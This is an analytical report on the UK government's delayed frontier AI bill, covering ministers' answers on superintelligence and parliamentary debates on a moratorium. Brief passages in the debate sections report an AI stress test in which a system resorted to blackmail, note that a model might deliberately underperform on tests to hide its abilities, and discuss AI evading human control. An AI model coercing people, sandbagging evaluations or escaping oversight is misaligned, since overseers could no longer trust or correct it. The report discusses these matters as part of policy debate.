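Pressure from the United States is the most common explanation, and it fits early 2025 well. Ministers promised a consultation in mid-January, Donald Trump took office on 20 January, and by late February Labour sources were telling journalists about a delay. Vallance partly confirmed it in July, when he told peers that Britain had to deal with AI regulation together with the US and the EU. But US pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Joe Biden was still president when Starmer left an AI bill out of the first King's Speech, and Kyle was still defending the bill a month after Trump had won the election. The evidence for American influence also comes mostly from anonymous sources. They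 may well have been right, but US pressure would also have been a convenient excuse for a minister who had lost enthusiasm for the bill for other reasons.

The copyright dispute was first given as a reason for the delay in June 2025, after the bill had missed two dates. It explains why Kyle wanted a wider bill, but not why the narrow one had to wait for it. Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities has little to do with paying musicians, and a government with a large majority could have passed the two measures separately. Combining them made the less controversial measure depend on the more controversial one. The data bill had become law by the time Vallance spoke on 21 July, which removed the obstacle, but the promised work produced no published proposals.

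Ministers also said throughout that existing regulators could handle most AI. This is a reasonable argument against a broad law like the EU's AI Act, although Lord Holmes pointed to a weakness when he asked who regulates AI in recruitment, where rejected applicants may not know that software turned them down. It was not an argument against the promised bill, because Kyle and Vallance both said that frontier AI cut across regulators' remits and needed separate treatment.

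The remaining explanation, economic policy, fits more of the dates than any other. Ministers always wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, but they changed their minds about whether regulation would help. In January 2025 they thought a clear law would attract investment. By May 2026 they were citing a claim that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were thinking of moving abroad, partly because of regulatory complexity. Those start-ups had little to fear from the original bill, which was aimed at a handful of frontier developers. The companies that ministers worried about offending were American, so the economic and American explanations are largely the same. Hersey adds another motive, that by 2026 the government cared more about building Britain's own AI capabilities than about safety.

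Public opposition did not delay the bill. Tech Monitor reported that 88% of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, thought the government should be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks.

Most likely, concern about American reactions delayed a bill that ministers still wanted, and they stopped wanting it during the delay. Nobody announced this change of mind, so its date is uncertain, but it came between July 2025, when Vallance was still promising to consult, and March 2026.

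### The case for waiting

In July 2025 Vallance made the best defence of the delay, telling peers it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" because AI was changing so quickly that any law would soon need revision. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, said that more than 150 European businesses had just asked the EU to pause its AI Act, complaining that it was rigid and complicated. Vallance replied that the EU itself seemed to want changes, and that by taking its time Britain "could end up having the best regulation in this area".

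Other facts supported his position. The most important developers are American, and if they resented a British law, they might delay their products here or cooperate less with the institute. Kyle had praised the companies for sharing commercially sensitive material with it. Ministers could also point to recent or pending laws that deal with particular harms from AI, including the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Bill.

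It was also plausible that the government could act quickly in a crisis. When British Steel's owner looked likely to shut down the company's furnaces in April 2025, ministers recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and it passed an emergency law that day.

But steel was an easier case, because ministers knew which plant they wanted to save and what powers they needed. An emergency law on frontier AI would have to settle which models it covered, what counted as a dangerous result and who could order a company to stop. A consultation was supposed to answer those questions in advance. Passing a law after something goes wrong also works only if the damage is limited, and Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

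The warning against haste also applies more strongly to a broad law than to Kyle's original one, which would have required companies to do what they had already agreed to. Viscount Colville, an independent peer, told Vallance that Google had signed a commitment to publish safety information with its frontier models, then released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 without it. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting safety testing on a statutory basis. Vallance talked about the institute's work and did not answer the question.

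A consultation in spring 2025 would have given ministers the views they said they lacked without committing them to anything. Caution can justify delaying a bill, but it doesn't explain why the government didn't even publish its consultation questions.

### The promise and the campaign

Labour published its manifesto in June 2024, several months before ControlAI began approaching parliamentarians, so the campaign did not bring about the pledge. ControlAI did not persuade Kyle of the need for a bill either, since he had argued for one that February.

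As the number of signatures grew, the government moved further from legislating. Ministers were still promising a consultation in the spring of 2025, when few parliamentarians had signed. By December the campaign was urging Starmer to resist American pressure against strict regulation, according to City AM. The number of ControlAI signatories peaked at about 125, eight days before a King's Speech that contained no AI bill.

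Ministers did not reverse any of the postponements, and no published explanation of the delays suggests that the campaign slowed them. The dates don't prove that the signatures had no effect, though, because ministers might otherwise have dropped the pledge earlier or more openly.

The wording of ControlAI's statement may have made it easier for ministers to do nothing. Its signatories asked ministers to deliver on a promise, and throughout 2025 ministers replied that they intended to. They could agree with almost everything the signatories wanted without giving a date.

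## Questions to ministers about superintelligence

As the government's plans for an AI bill faded, members of both Houses began asking ministers about superintelligence by name. At least seven of the questions they put between October 2025 and September 2026 use the word "superintelligence" or "superintelligent":

| Date asked | House and type | Asked by | Subject | Seeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | Lords, written | Baroness Eaton (Conservative) | Whether the government has assessed the risk to national security | Information |
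| 29 October 2025 | Lords, written | A peer | Which powers ministers are considering for legislation | Regulation |
| 26 November 2025 | Commons, written | An MP | How DSIT is monitoring and regulating superintelligence | Regulation |
| 3 December 2025 | Lords, written | Lord Robathan (Conservative) | What assessment the government has made of the risks | Information |
| 26 January 2026 | Lords, oral | Lord Hunt (Labour) | Plans to regulate development | Regulation |
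| 3 February 2026 | Lords, oral | Baroness Berger (Labour) | When superintelligence will arrive and how it will affect the UK | Information |
| 11 September 2026 | Lords, written | Lord Goldsmith (Conservative) | Talks with other governments on international regulation | Regulation |

Peers asked three of these questions in 2025 and three in 2026, and an MP asked one in 2025. The count is based on the wording of individual questions on Parliament's website and on two sites that republish its records, Parallel Parliament and Westminster Brief. It is a minimum because it does not come from a complete search of Hansard, and it excludes follow-up questions.

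MPs raised the subject more often than the count suggests, because they tended to use other terms. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they submitted written questions about transformative AI, AI's risks and impact on society, safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence, and loss of control. A question on 9 December used the words of the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, who had warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems" that may evade human control.

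### The written answers

Baroness Eaton asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment. In her reply of 7 November, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister at DSIT, did not say whether it had. She wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". She added that AISI was building an evidence base on risks including chemical and biological weapons, fraud and loss of control over autonomous systems.

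On 3 December Narayan gave an MP almost the same text. He reversed the order of the first two sentences, left out the mention of fraud and added that the government "remains committed to taking further steps, where required". The MP had asked about "appropriate regulation", and only the added line came close to addressing it. Two weeks later Lloyd sent a nearly identical answer, without the line about further steps, to Lord Robathan, who had asked what assessment the government had made of the risks. Lloyd named the body studying them but did not say what it had concluded.

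In October a peer asked which powers ministers were considering, assuming that they were still preparing a law. Lloyd began his answer with the familiar sentence about debate and uncertainty, then said that existing rules already regulated AI.

Officials draft these answers and reuse wording that ministers have already approved, so some repetition is normal and makes changes easier to spot. The wording changed on 5 March 2026, when Narayan answered an MP who had asked how DSIT defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. He gave no definition, but described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He ended with a new condition for legislation, which the government would introduce "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist".

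That was a stricter test than in January 2025, when ministers accepted the need for a law without first asking for evidence of a gap.

### Three exchanges in the Lords

Oral questions are harder for ministers to answer from a prepared text, because other peers can ask follow-up questions. The Lords held three such exchanges on advanced AI between 22 January and 3 February 2026.

Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, opened the first exchange by asking whether Britain was prepared for rapid progress in AI. Lord Leong, a government whip who answered for DSIT, pointed to AISI and the government's plan for the AI industry, according to the transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Ritchie, also Labour, then asked for a timetable. She said the government had promised to consult and legislate on superintelligence, which experts warned could lead to human extinction. Leong gave no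 date and didn't dispute the promise. He described a "proportionate, context-based approach" in which existing regulators apply principles such as safety and fairness to their own sectors.

Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked which specific mechanisms would keep increasingly autonomous systems under human control. Leong named none. He said that progress "has never been risk-free", mentioned the moon landing and Henry Ford, and then spoke about the £500 million the government was investing in British AI. Earlier he had said that AISI "does all the necessary tests to ensure safety before any products are rolled out". This overstated AISI's role, because the institute depends on the companies' cooperation.

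Four days later Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Lloyd's reply, in the transcript of 26 January, was more sceptical than her written answers. She said people disagreed about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable", and she left out the remark about taking the possibility seriously, but she said AISI would look for "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence". Hunt quoted warnings from MI5 and from AISI itself about losing control of AI, and urged her to start talking to other countries about safety controls. Lloyd agreed that international collaboration was critical, but repeated that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use.

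Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation, raised the missing bill. He read out the manifesto pledge and asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not even published a consultation. Lloyd said the government did not "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions". She said she would keep peers informed "should and when we bring forward a consultation".

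Vallance was still promising a consultation six months earlier, so the word "should" in Lloyd's answer suggests that ministers had given up on the bill, or were close to doing so, by late January 2026.

The same day, Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, modelled on the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s. Lloyd replied by praising AISI's research. Lord Browne argued that the prospect of stricter rules later can hold back innovation now, and asked for an assurance that existing regulatory structures were adequate. Lloyd listed what the government was doing to equip regulators, but did not give the assurance.

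On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when AI that surpasses human capabilities would arrive. Leong said that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030", and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security. No minister had given a date in the earlier answers. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", but he had only reported what some experts believed could happen, without endorsing their view. Lord Ranger, a Conservative with business interests in AI, said most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Leong did not say which date the government used in its planning.

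Berger also asked when the government would introduce regulation with independent tests of models before and after release. Leong replied, "We will legislate where necessary", and said ministers would do so carefully and without stifling innovation. Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might copy a Californian law under which developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong said, "We are doing a lot already, but we must do more", and then talked about AI skills and small businesses.

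The published transcripts of these answers differ. Leong cites a "principal SPACE framework" in Parallel Parliament's copy, but Westminster Brief has "principals-based approach", so the first version is probably a transcription error and not the name of a policy.

### After the King's Speech

The King's Speech on 13 May settled the timetable question for the new session. A week later, an MP told Narayan in the Commons that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats, and asked for enforceable, internationally agreed standards. According to the transcript published by Westminster Brief, Narayan listed the rules that apply at the point of use, new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act, and AISI's work, with "some voluntary requirements on top of that".

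Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan said that a number of those instances were already illegal, and that conversations on further policy were continuing. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan replied that 75% of the plan for the AI industry was complete.

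Peers returned to AI legislation on 16 July, four days before Burnham became prime minister. Nobody used the word "superintelligence". The minister first offered the Regulating for Growth Bill, which contains no duties on frontier developers. The peer who had opened the exchange then noted that AISI has no powers to compel companies, and asked when regulation would come. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to", and said the government had done so with the Online Safety Act. That act became law in 2023, under a Conservative government.

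Lord Goldsmith's question in September was the first of the seven to receive an answer from the Burnham government. DSIT no longer existed, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that its abolition had already prompted an urgent question in the Lords. Goldsmith had asked about talks with other governments on regulating superintelligent AI, so the Foreign Office replied. Lord Wood of Anfield's answer of 28 September described a UK-chaired international network that works on how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. He did not mention superintelligence or any talks about regulation.

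### The recurring lines

Ministers mostly repeated four lines. The table shows which of these lines appear in each of ten of their answers, counting an oral exchange as one answer.

| Answer | The debate is uncertain | AISI is assessing the risk | Existing rules or regulators apply | Legislation or action where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025, Lloyd | Yes | Yes | | |
| 3 December 2025, Narayan | Yes | Yes | | "Further steps" |
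| 17 December 2025, Lloyd | Yes | Yes | | |
| 22 January 2026, Leong | | Yes | Yes | |
| 26 January 2026, Lloyd | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 February 2026, Leong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 March 2026, Narayan | | Yes | | Yes |
| 20 May 2026, Narayan | | Yes | Yes | |
| 16 July 2026, Lords minister | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 28 September 2026, Wood | | Yes | Yes | "Targeted action" |

Ministers mention AISI in every answer. This is relevant to a question about risk, because the institute studies loss of control, but it is a weaker reply to a question about regulation, because AISI is not a regulator. The line about existing regulators is similarly weak, because they can act when a hospital or bank uses AI, but a company could train a superintelligence before any hospital or bank had used it.

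After 3 February, ministers stopped using the line about uncertainty, perhaps only because most of the later questions were about frontier AI or legislation in general. They did not repeat the 2030 forecast in later answers either, so it looks more like a one-off briefing line than a new official estimate.

The language did become firmer under Burnham, though mostly outside answers to written questions. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement of 7 September, Narayan warned of "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI's capabilities outpaced the means to control it. He said in another statement on 12 October that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks. The clearest change came in reply to an oral question. On 30 November Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,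 asked the prime minister about companies using AI to improve AI. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read from a letter in which AISI reported evidence that this was speeding up development. Ten months earlier, Lloyd had been telling peers that people disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable.

### What members asked for, and what they got

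None of the seven questions asks for a ban. Three seek information and four concern regulation, although Goldsmith's asks only whether talks are taking place. Ritchie, Clement-Jones and Berger made the most direct demands for a bill, in follow-up questions. Hunt went furthest, but in a separate short debate on an international moratorium, which he opened on 29 January. Goldsmith signed the September letter calling for a ban, but on the day of the letter he asked about a "regulatory approach to minimise the dangers". Members may have expected a question about a ban to produce a flat refusal that ministers could later quote back at them.

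A member who asks a question gets the government's position on the record. Ministers must not knowingly mislead Parliament and should correct their mistakes, so an answer is reasonable evidence of government policy on the day, but it doesn't oblige them to keep to that policy. For instance, no one could hold ministers to the dates they had given for the consultation.

The member can ask again, but Commons rules bar repeating questions that ministers have already answered. Staff now use an AI tool to list earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one, then decide themselves whether the rule applies, according to UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). MPs who want to return to superintelligence therefore have to find a new angle, which is another reason not to treat the number of questions as a measure of interest.

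Ministers' answers can still be useful later. Narayan promised to legislate where evidence revealed "serious gaps", which gave critics a standard to hold him to. The gaps that Byrne's committee listed in November are the kind of evidence he had asked for.

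## Debates in the Lords and Commons

Parliament held four debates on advanced AI between December 2025 and June 2026, one in the Commons and three in the Lords. Apart from ministers, 15 MPs and 32 peers made speeches, and six of the peers spoke in more than one debate.

### Where the speakers stood

The table sorts the 54 speeches by what each speaker asked for. "Binding rules" covers any new law or legal power short of a ban, including laws on particular uses of AI. "Present approach" means relying on existing regulators and voluntary testing. The count leaves out ministers and four MPs who only interrupted other people's speeches.

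| Debate | Speeches | Ban or moratorium | Binding rules | Present approach | No clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (Iqbal Mohamed, Commons, 10 December 2025) | 15 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Keeping advanced AI controllable (Lord Fairfax, Lords, 8 January 2026) | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| An international moratorium on superintelligence (Lord Hunt, Lords, 29 January 2026) | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
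| A cross-sector AI bill (Lord Holmes, Lords, 4 June 2026) | 17 | 0 | 13 | 2 | 2 |

Some of these speeches are hard to classify. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, agreed with almost everything Fairfax said, presumably including his call for a ban, but she asked only for legislation, so she is counted under binding rules. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, opposed new rules at home but wanted an international framework negotiated with the United States, and is counted under the present approach. Another reader might classify a few speeches differently, but most speakers clearly wanted new law, and only eight, one MP and seven peers, supported a ban or moratorium.

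The subject of each debate also affected the result. In January the Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium the only safe way forward. In June, when the question was about a cross-sector bill, he asked for "guardrails at the point of development", which does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind.

Mohamed's debate was the broadest. He described the danger of losing control of superintelligence and asked for an AI bill. The backbenchers who followed had three minutes each and mostly talked about harms people already face, including voice-cloning scams, chatbots that give mental health advice, apps that undress women in photographs, and the use of novels to train AI without payment. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described an AI copy of himself that he had built for constituents and shut down that month because it made more work than it saved. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament,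 only four of the 15 speakers mentioned superintelligence.

Anneliese Dodds made the most specific request for regulation, asking for compulsory tests of frontier models before release and for companies to be open about safety. Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru called for a ban. He said it had to be global, with the United States and China taking part, and should last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely. He wanted Britain to host another summit like the one at Bletchley Park in 2023.

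### The MI5 warning and Fairfax's demands

Fairfax, a Conservative peer, based his debate on a warning that Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave in his annual speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. Most of the speech is about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. Near the end, McCallum said MI5 also needed to "scope out" potential future risks from autonomous AI systems that may evade human control. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype and was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

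Fairfax quoted the warning in full in his formal question, but in his speech he left out the words "potential future". This made the risk sound more like one MI5 had found than one it had begun to think about. McCallum's remarks support the claim that losing control of AI is a proper concern for the security services. They don't support any particular policy, so Fairfax had to base his case for a ban on other evidence, mainly warnings from AI scientists and company heads.

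He made three demands, recorded in the transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2026):

1. The government should publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction.
2. It should prevent the development of superintelligence on UK soil.
3. It should champion an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence.

A minister could recognise the threat in a single sentence. A domestic ban would need an act of Parliament but not the agreement of other countries, and it would cover Google DeepMind, a leading developer headquartered in London. An international ban would depend on the United States and China. Fairfax thought the world might have only five years to act, and Cass feared it had less.

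Lord Goldsmith also backed a prohibition, to last until people know how to control such systems. Most of the others wanted less than a ban. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who has campaigned on children's safety online, was more worried about dependence. She argued that Britain was building American AI into its defence and public services without being able to inspect it or switch supplier, and that people could lose control this way long before any dramatic accident.

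The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate covers both fears. People could lose control passively, by handing over decisions to systems too fast or complex for them to check, or a system could actively undermine their control. According to the briefing, experts agreed at the time that no existing AI could actively do this, although AISI had found that some of the necessary abilities were improving. Experts disagreed about when, if ever, it would become a significant risk.

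Speakers sometimes claimed more than this evidence supported. Several cited an experiment in which an AI system resorted to blackmail, and Goldsmith called it a glimpse of "what losing control looks like". The Library describes it as a stress test in a hypothetical company. The result is a reason to worry about how a more capable system might behave, but no real company lost control of anything. The Bishop of Hereford later wrongly described such systems as early examples of "super AI".

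### Hunt's case for a moratorium

Hunt's debate three weeks later was the only one of the four whose title mentioned a halt to superintelligence. He was milder in his speech, where he asked ministers to ensure that development proceeds only in a "safe and controllable manner" and to start discussing an international agreement with other countries (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Hunt argued that each company feels compelled to move faster because its rivals are doing so, and one that slows down alone falls behind. Armed forces face the same pressure. But a state that builds AI into its weapons and infrastructure could lose control of them, and Hunt argued that no government, including those of the United States and China, wants that. Rivals therefore share an interest that a treaty could protect.

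He pointed out that countries had reached such agreements in equally bad times, including a nuclear treaty during the Cold War and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Lord Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years, but the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. The examples show that hostile governments can agree to give things up. They are less helpful on enforcement, because inspectors can identify a chemical far more easily than they can judge how intelligent a computer program is.

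Hunt and Baroness Foster also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the previous week that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. This is weak evidence that the industry is ready to stop, because his support depended on everyone else agreeing, and getting that agreement is the main difficulty.

Supporters of a moratorium also differed on when it should end. Foster cited an international statement calling for a prohibition until there is scientific and public consensus. The bishop wanted one until developers could give machines wisdom and love, and could shut them down safely. The bishop's condition would be harder to verify, since nobody could certify that a machine had learned to love, while a scientific panel could at least report on whether experts agree about safety.

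### The Warnock committee as a model

Hunt took his most original argument from Baroness Harding. On 8 January, she had told peers about the committee on human fertilisation and embryology that Mary Warnock chaired between 1982 and 1984. It recommended that human embryos not be kept alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At the time, Harding said, they survived there for only a couple of days. Hunt concluded that Warnock had settled the moral question before the technology existed, and that Britain could do the same for superintelligence. He also repeated Harding's claim that clear rules had given British researchers a competitive advantage, which counters the argument that regulation drives research abroad.

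The history supports much of this. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, writes that until 2016 scientists could keep embryos alive for only about seven days. That is longer than Harding's figure, but half the limit. In 2016 an American team and a British team came close to day 14. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, both stopped there or when the primitive streak, an early sign of the body's structure, appeared. The British team was obeying the law, and the American team was following an international norm. The limit had been proposed more than 30 years earlier, and it held when scientists were first able to break it.

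But Hunt exaggerated how far ahead of the science the committee was. He said its work on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) came long before the science made it possible, but the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, four years before the committee met. The limit also originated in America, where a government ethics board proposed 14 days in 1979, as *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts. Warnock's committee was dealing with a technology already in use and chose a limit that the technology was still some way from reaching. The equivalent today would be an inquiry into current frontier models that also set a limit for their successors.

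The larger difficulty is where to draw that line. Warnock explained her choice in an article for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics. If her committee had set the limit at a stage of development, a scientist accused of breaking the law could have replied that the embryo was growing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate every case. A limit in days avoided the problem, because "everyone can count up to 14" and inspectors can check a laboratory's records. The law that Parliament passed in 1990 also requires research to stop at a stage of development, the primitive streak, if that appears first, but nobody has to look for the streak to prove that an embryo is 15 days old.

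Superintelligence has no fixed marker like day 14 in embryo research. The peers who defined it spoke of AI that outperforms all human beings or surpasses them in every domain. These are stages of development, and deciding whether a model had reached one would take the kind of expert investigation that Warnock wanted to avoid. A laboratory knows in advance when an embryo will reach day 14, whereas a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. According to the Library's briefing, a model might also deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities.

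Lawmakers could set a threshold based on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. Companies can calculate this in advance and inspectors could check it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so Parliament would have to keep lowering the threshold. That would still work if a regulator could revise it quickly. The Sobel bill, introduced eight months after Hunt's debate, instead defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, which again requires a judgement about each system.

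Warnock's committee is also an odd precedent for a moratorium, because it allowed embryo research up to a limit, as a compromise between people who wanted none and people who wanted it for as long as it was technically possible. Its first recommendation was to set up a regulator. According to Cavaliere, the committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. Three of its members still refused to support the recommendation on embryo research, and Parliament did not legislate until 1990. If Fairfax was right that the world has five years, an inquiry on that timetable would report in time, but the law would come too late.

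Harding and Hunt drew different lessons. Harding wanted a commission of ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to decide what AI should be allowed to do, and in June she told peers that banning the technology was "a really bad idea". Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, supported her commission as an alternative to a moratorium. Clement-Jones, who supported both a prohibition and the Warnock approach, pointed out that a Lords committee had recommended that approach eight years earlier and nobody had followed it.

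The 14-day rule is under review. Britain's fertility regulator wants to extend the limit to 28 days, as the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics is examining the ethics. The review helps Hunt's side a little, because it is an example of a strict limit on a technology that Parliament can reconsider once scientists know more about what lies beyond it.

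### Objections and replies

Nobody in Hunt's debate said that superintelligence was safe. Those who opposed a moratorium mostly doubted that it would work.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, called a moratorium highly desirable but thought it impossible in the short term. She said that while Donald Trump was president, the United States would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. In the meantime, she wanted Britain to act alone by requiring companies to report how they use AI and submit to audits, and researchers to tell the government what they were working on. Hunt had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that the Cold War had not prevented treaties.

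By June the US government had dropped its blanket opposition to government oversight of AI. Two peers told the Lords that Trump had just issued an order for the government to examine new frontier models before release. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, said developers had to comply, while Lord Taylor of Warwick treated the scheme as voluntary and wanted a compulsory one in Britain. Even a compulsory check would fall far short of a moratorium.

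Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, made the strongest case against a moratorium. Building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium, huge facilities and the resources of a state, all of which other countries can detect, yet North Korea still built one. He argued that superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide. He also thought whoever built it first would probably win everything, so a "one-sided moratorium" would leave the West at the mercy of North Korea or al-Qaeda. Ben Spencer, his party's spokesman in the Commons debate, had made a similar point in December, calling it naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international protocols.

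But Hunt had asked about an international moratorium, and Foster had specified verifiable commitments from all the major AI-developing nations. Markham's objection is stronger against Fairfax's demand for a ban on UK soil, which Britain could adopt alone. Markham was the last speaker before the minister, so the moratorium's supporters had no chance to reply.

Goldsmith had offered a partial reply on 8 January. The most advanced AI depends on chips that companies can make only with a small supply of specialised machines, and developers install those chips in enormous data centres. He suggested that governments could control who gets the chips or require emergency shutdown mechanisms in the data centres. As long as frontier models need such facilities, a terrorist group could hardly train one in secret. Markham's fear becomes more realistic if training gets much cheaper or someone steals a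 finished model.

The underlying disagreement is about what it would mean to win the race. Markham assumed that the winner could use superintelligence against others. Supporters of a moratorium believe that nobody yet knows how to control it, in which case being first is no advantage. Markham partly accepted the danger and wanted almost unlimited spending on checking that models are aligned with human aims and on "kill switches", which Britain could then offer to the rest of the world.

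Tarassenko said a moratorium would be unenforceable, a view he had reached after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, but he did not explain why. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, agreed that one would be hard to negotiate and harder to enforce, but said there was no choice. His conclusion follows if the alternative is likely to be extinction, but it doesn't show that a moratorium would succeed.

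The problem of definition came up in both January debates. Viscount Camrose argued that regulation would always lag behind unless countries agreed on what artificial general intelligence is. Tarassenko suggested using a scale from a Google DeepMind paper, which runs from level 1, equal to an unskilled person, to level 5, better than everyone. The scale rates narrow systems separately from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is already at level 5 in its field, while he placed general AI at level 1. He thought the next generation of models would probably reach level 2, and wanted ministers to consult on regulating that step, including whether to compel companies to open their models to testing. Under this approach, Parliament could act before agreeing on where superintelligence begins.

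Other speakers worried about what the world would lose under a moratorium. Lord Patel, a crossbench peer and doctor, said that AI could help people treat disease, find new sources of energy and manage climate change, and that moratoriums do not work. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, arguing that discovery is part of human nature. A ban on superintelligence would avoid some of these losses because it would still allow narrow AI, including AlphaFold and most medical tools. But patients would still miss out on cures if a more general system could find ones that narrow systems cannot. Supporters of a moratorium didn't deny this, and argued that the risk was too great.

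### How the ministers replied

Kanishka Narayan, replying to Mohamed's debate in December, said the vast majority of AI should be regulated where people use it. He did not take up Lake's proposal for a prohibition or a new safety summit, and said Britain was already working with allies on security standards. He would not say whether the government planned an AI bill.

Lord Leong replied to Fairfax on 8 January. He called MI5's warning relevant to national security and said it was about responsibility, with no need for panic. He accepted none of Fairfax's three demands. He said that acting without a shared scientific understanding risked either underreacting to threats or "overcorrecting against innovation". He added that the government was putting up to £15 million into research on keeping AI under control.

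Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating only the use of AI let developers escape regulation. Leong replied that AI has several layers, including data, models and infrastructure, and that ministers were still working out which to regulate. He later added that he personally thought it would be very difficult for one bill to cover everything. His answer suggested that in January 2026 the government had not settled a question that Labour's 2024 manifesto appeared to have answered.

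Baroness Lloyd's reply to Hunt on 29 January matters most, because he had asked directly what plans the government had for an international moratorium. She spoke for about ten minutes without using the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". She said AISI had tested more than 30 models and repeated the case for relying on existing regulators. She also described Britain's work in international bodies, including the evaluation network that Lord Wood would cite in September, but none of that work aims to stop anyone from building AI systems. She said the government was prepared to take further action but again declined to speculate about legislation.

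Lloyd ended by arguing for a different course, Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI, which she called "the way that will keep us safest of all" because it matters who builds and influences the models. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal. Lloyd never explicitly rejected it, but she effectively did so by listing the government's plans and leaving out a moratorium.

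Lloyd's argument has some force, because a country with its own AI industry has more influence over international standards than one that only buys the products. But it is a better response to fears about foreign dependence, like Kidron's, than to Hunt's concern. He had argued that competition was making AI dangerous, and Lloyd replied that Britain needed to be competitive. A strong AI industry would not protect Britain from a system that its developers couldn't control. Leong had acknowledged three weeks earlier that American companies were the main providers of frontier AI, so Britain's influence over them was limited.

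In June, Lloyd answered Holmes's debate along similar lines, also mentioning the Regulating for Growth Bill and letters asking 19 regulators how they would enable safe innovation. She finished with seven minutes left, and Lord Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, asked her to use the time to explain why the government had dropped its original plan to legislate. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), she replied that AI has many uses and that regulators understand their own sectors. These points supported the current policy but did not explain the change, because they had been equally true in 2024.

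Harper had made the question easier for her by describing the original plan as a cross-sector law. Her answer didn't address the narrower promise Labour had made, which Lord Watson, a Labour peer, had raised earlier in the debate. Watson cited Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its dangerous capabilities. The risk came from the model itself, and another company might have released it. Young used the same case to argue instead that companies already have a commercial reason to take care. Anthropic's caution is some evidence for his view, but it doesn't show what a less careful competitor would do.

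### The two Houses compared

Calls for new law were about equally common in both Houses. Speakers called for binding rules short of a ban in eight of the 15 Commons speeches and 23 of the 39 Lords speeches. Peers gave superintelligence itself much more attention than MPs did, and seven of the eight supporters of a ban or moratorium sat in the Lords.

Part of the explanation is that Mohamed's motion covered all of AI safety, whereas Fairfax and Hunt asked narrower questions that attracted people who already cared about the subject. ControlAI also helped both peers prepare. MPs have constituents who bring them problems with scams and chatbots, and several used their three minutes to talk about those problems. Peers have no constituents, so they can spend their time on a danger that voters are not yet complaining about.

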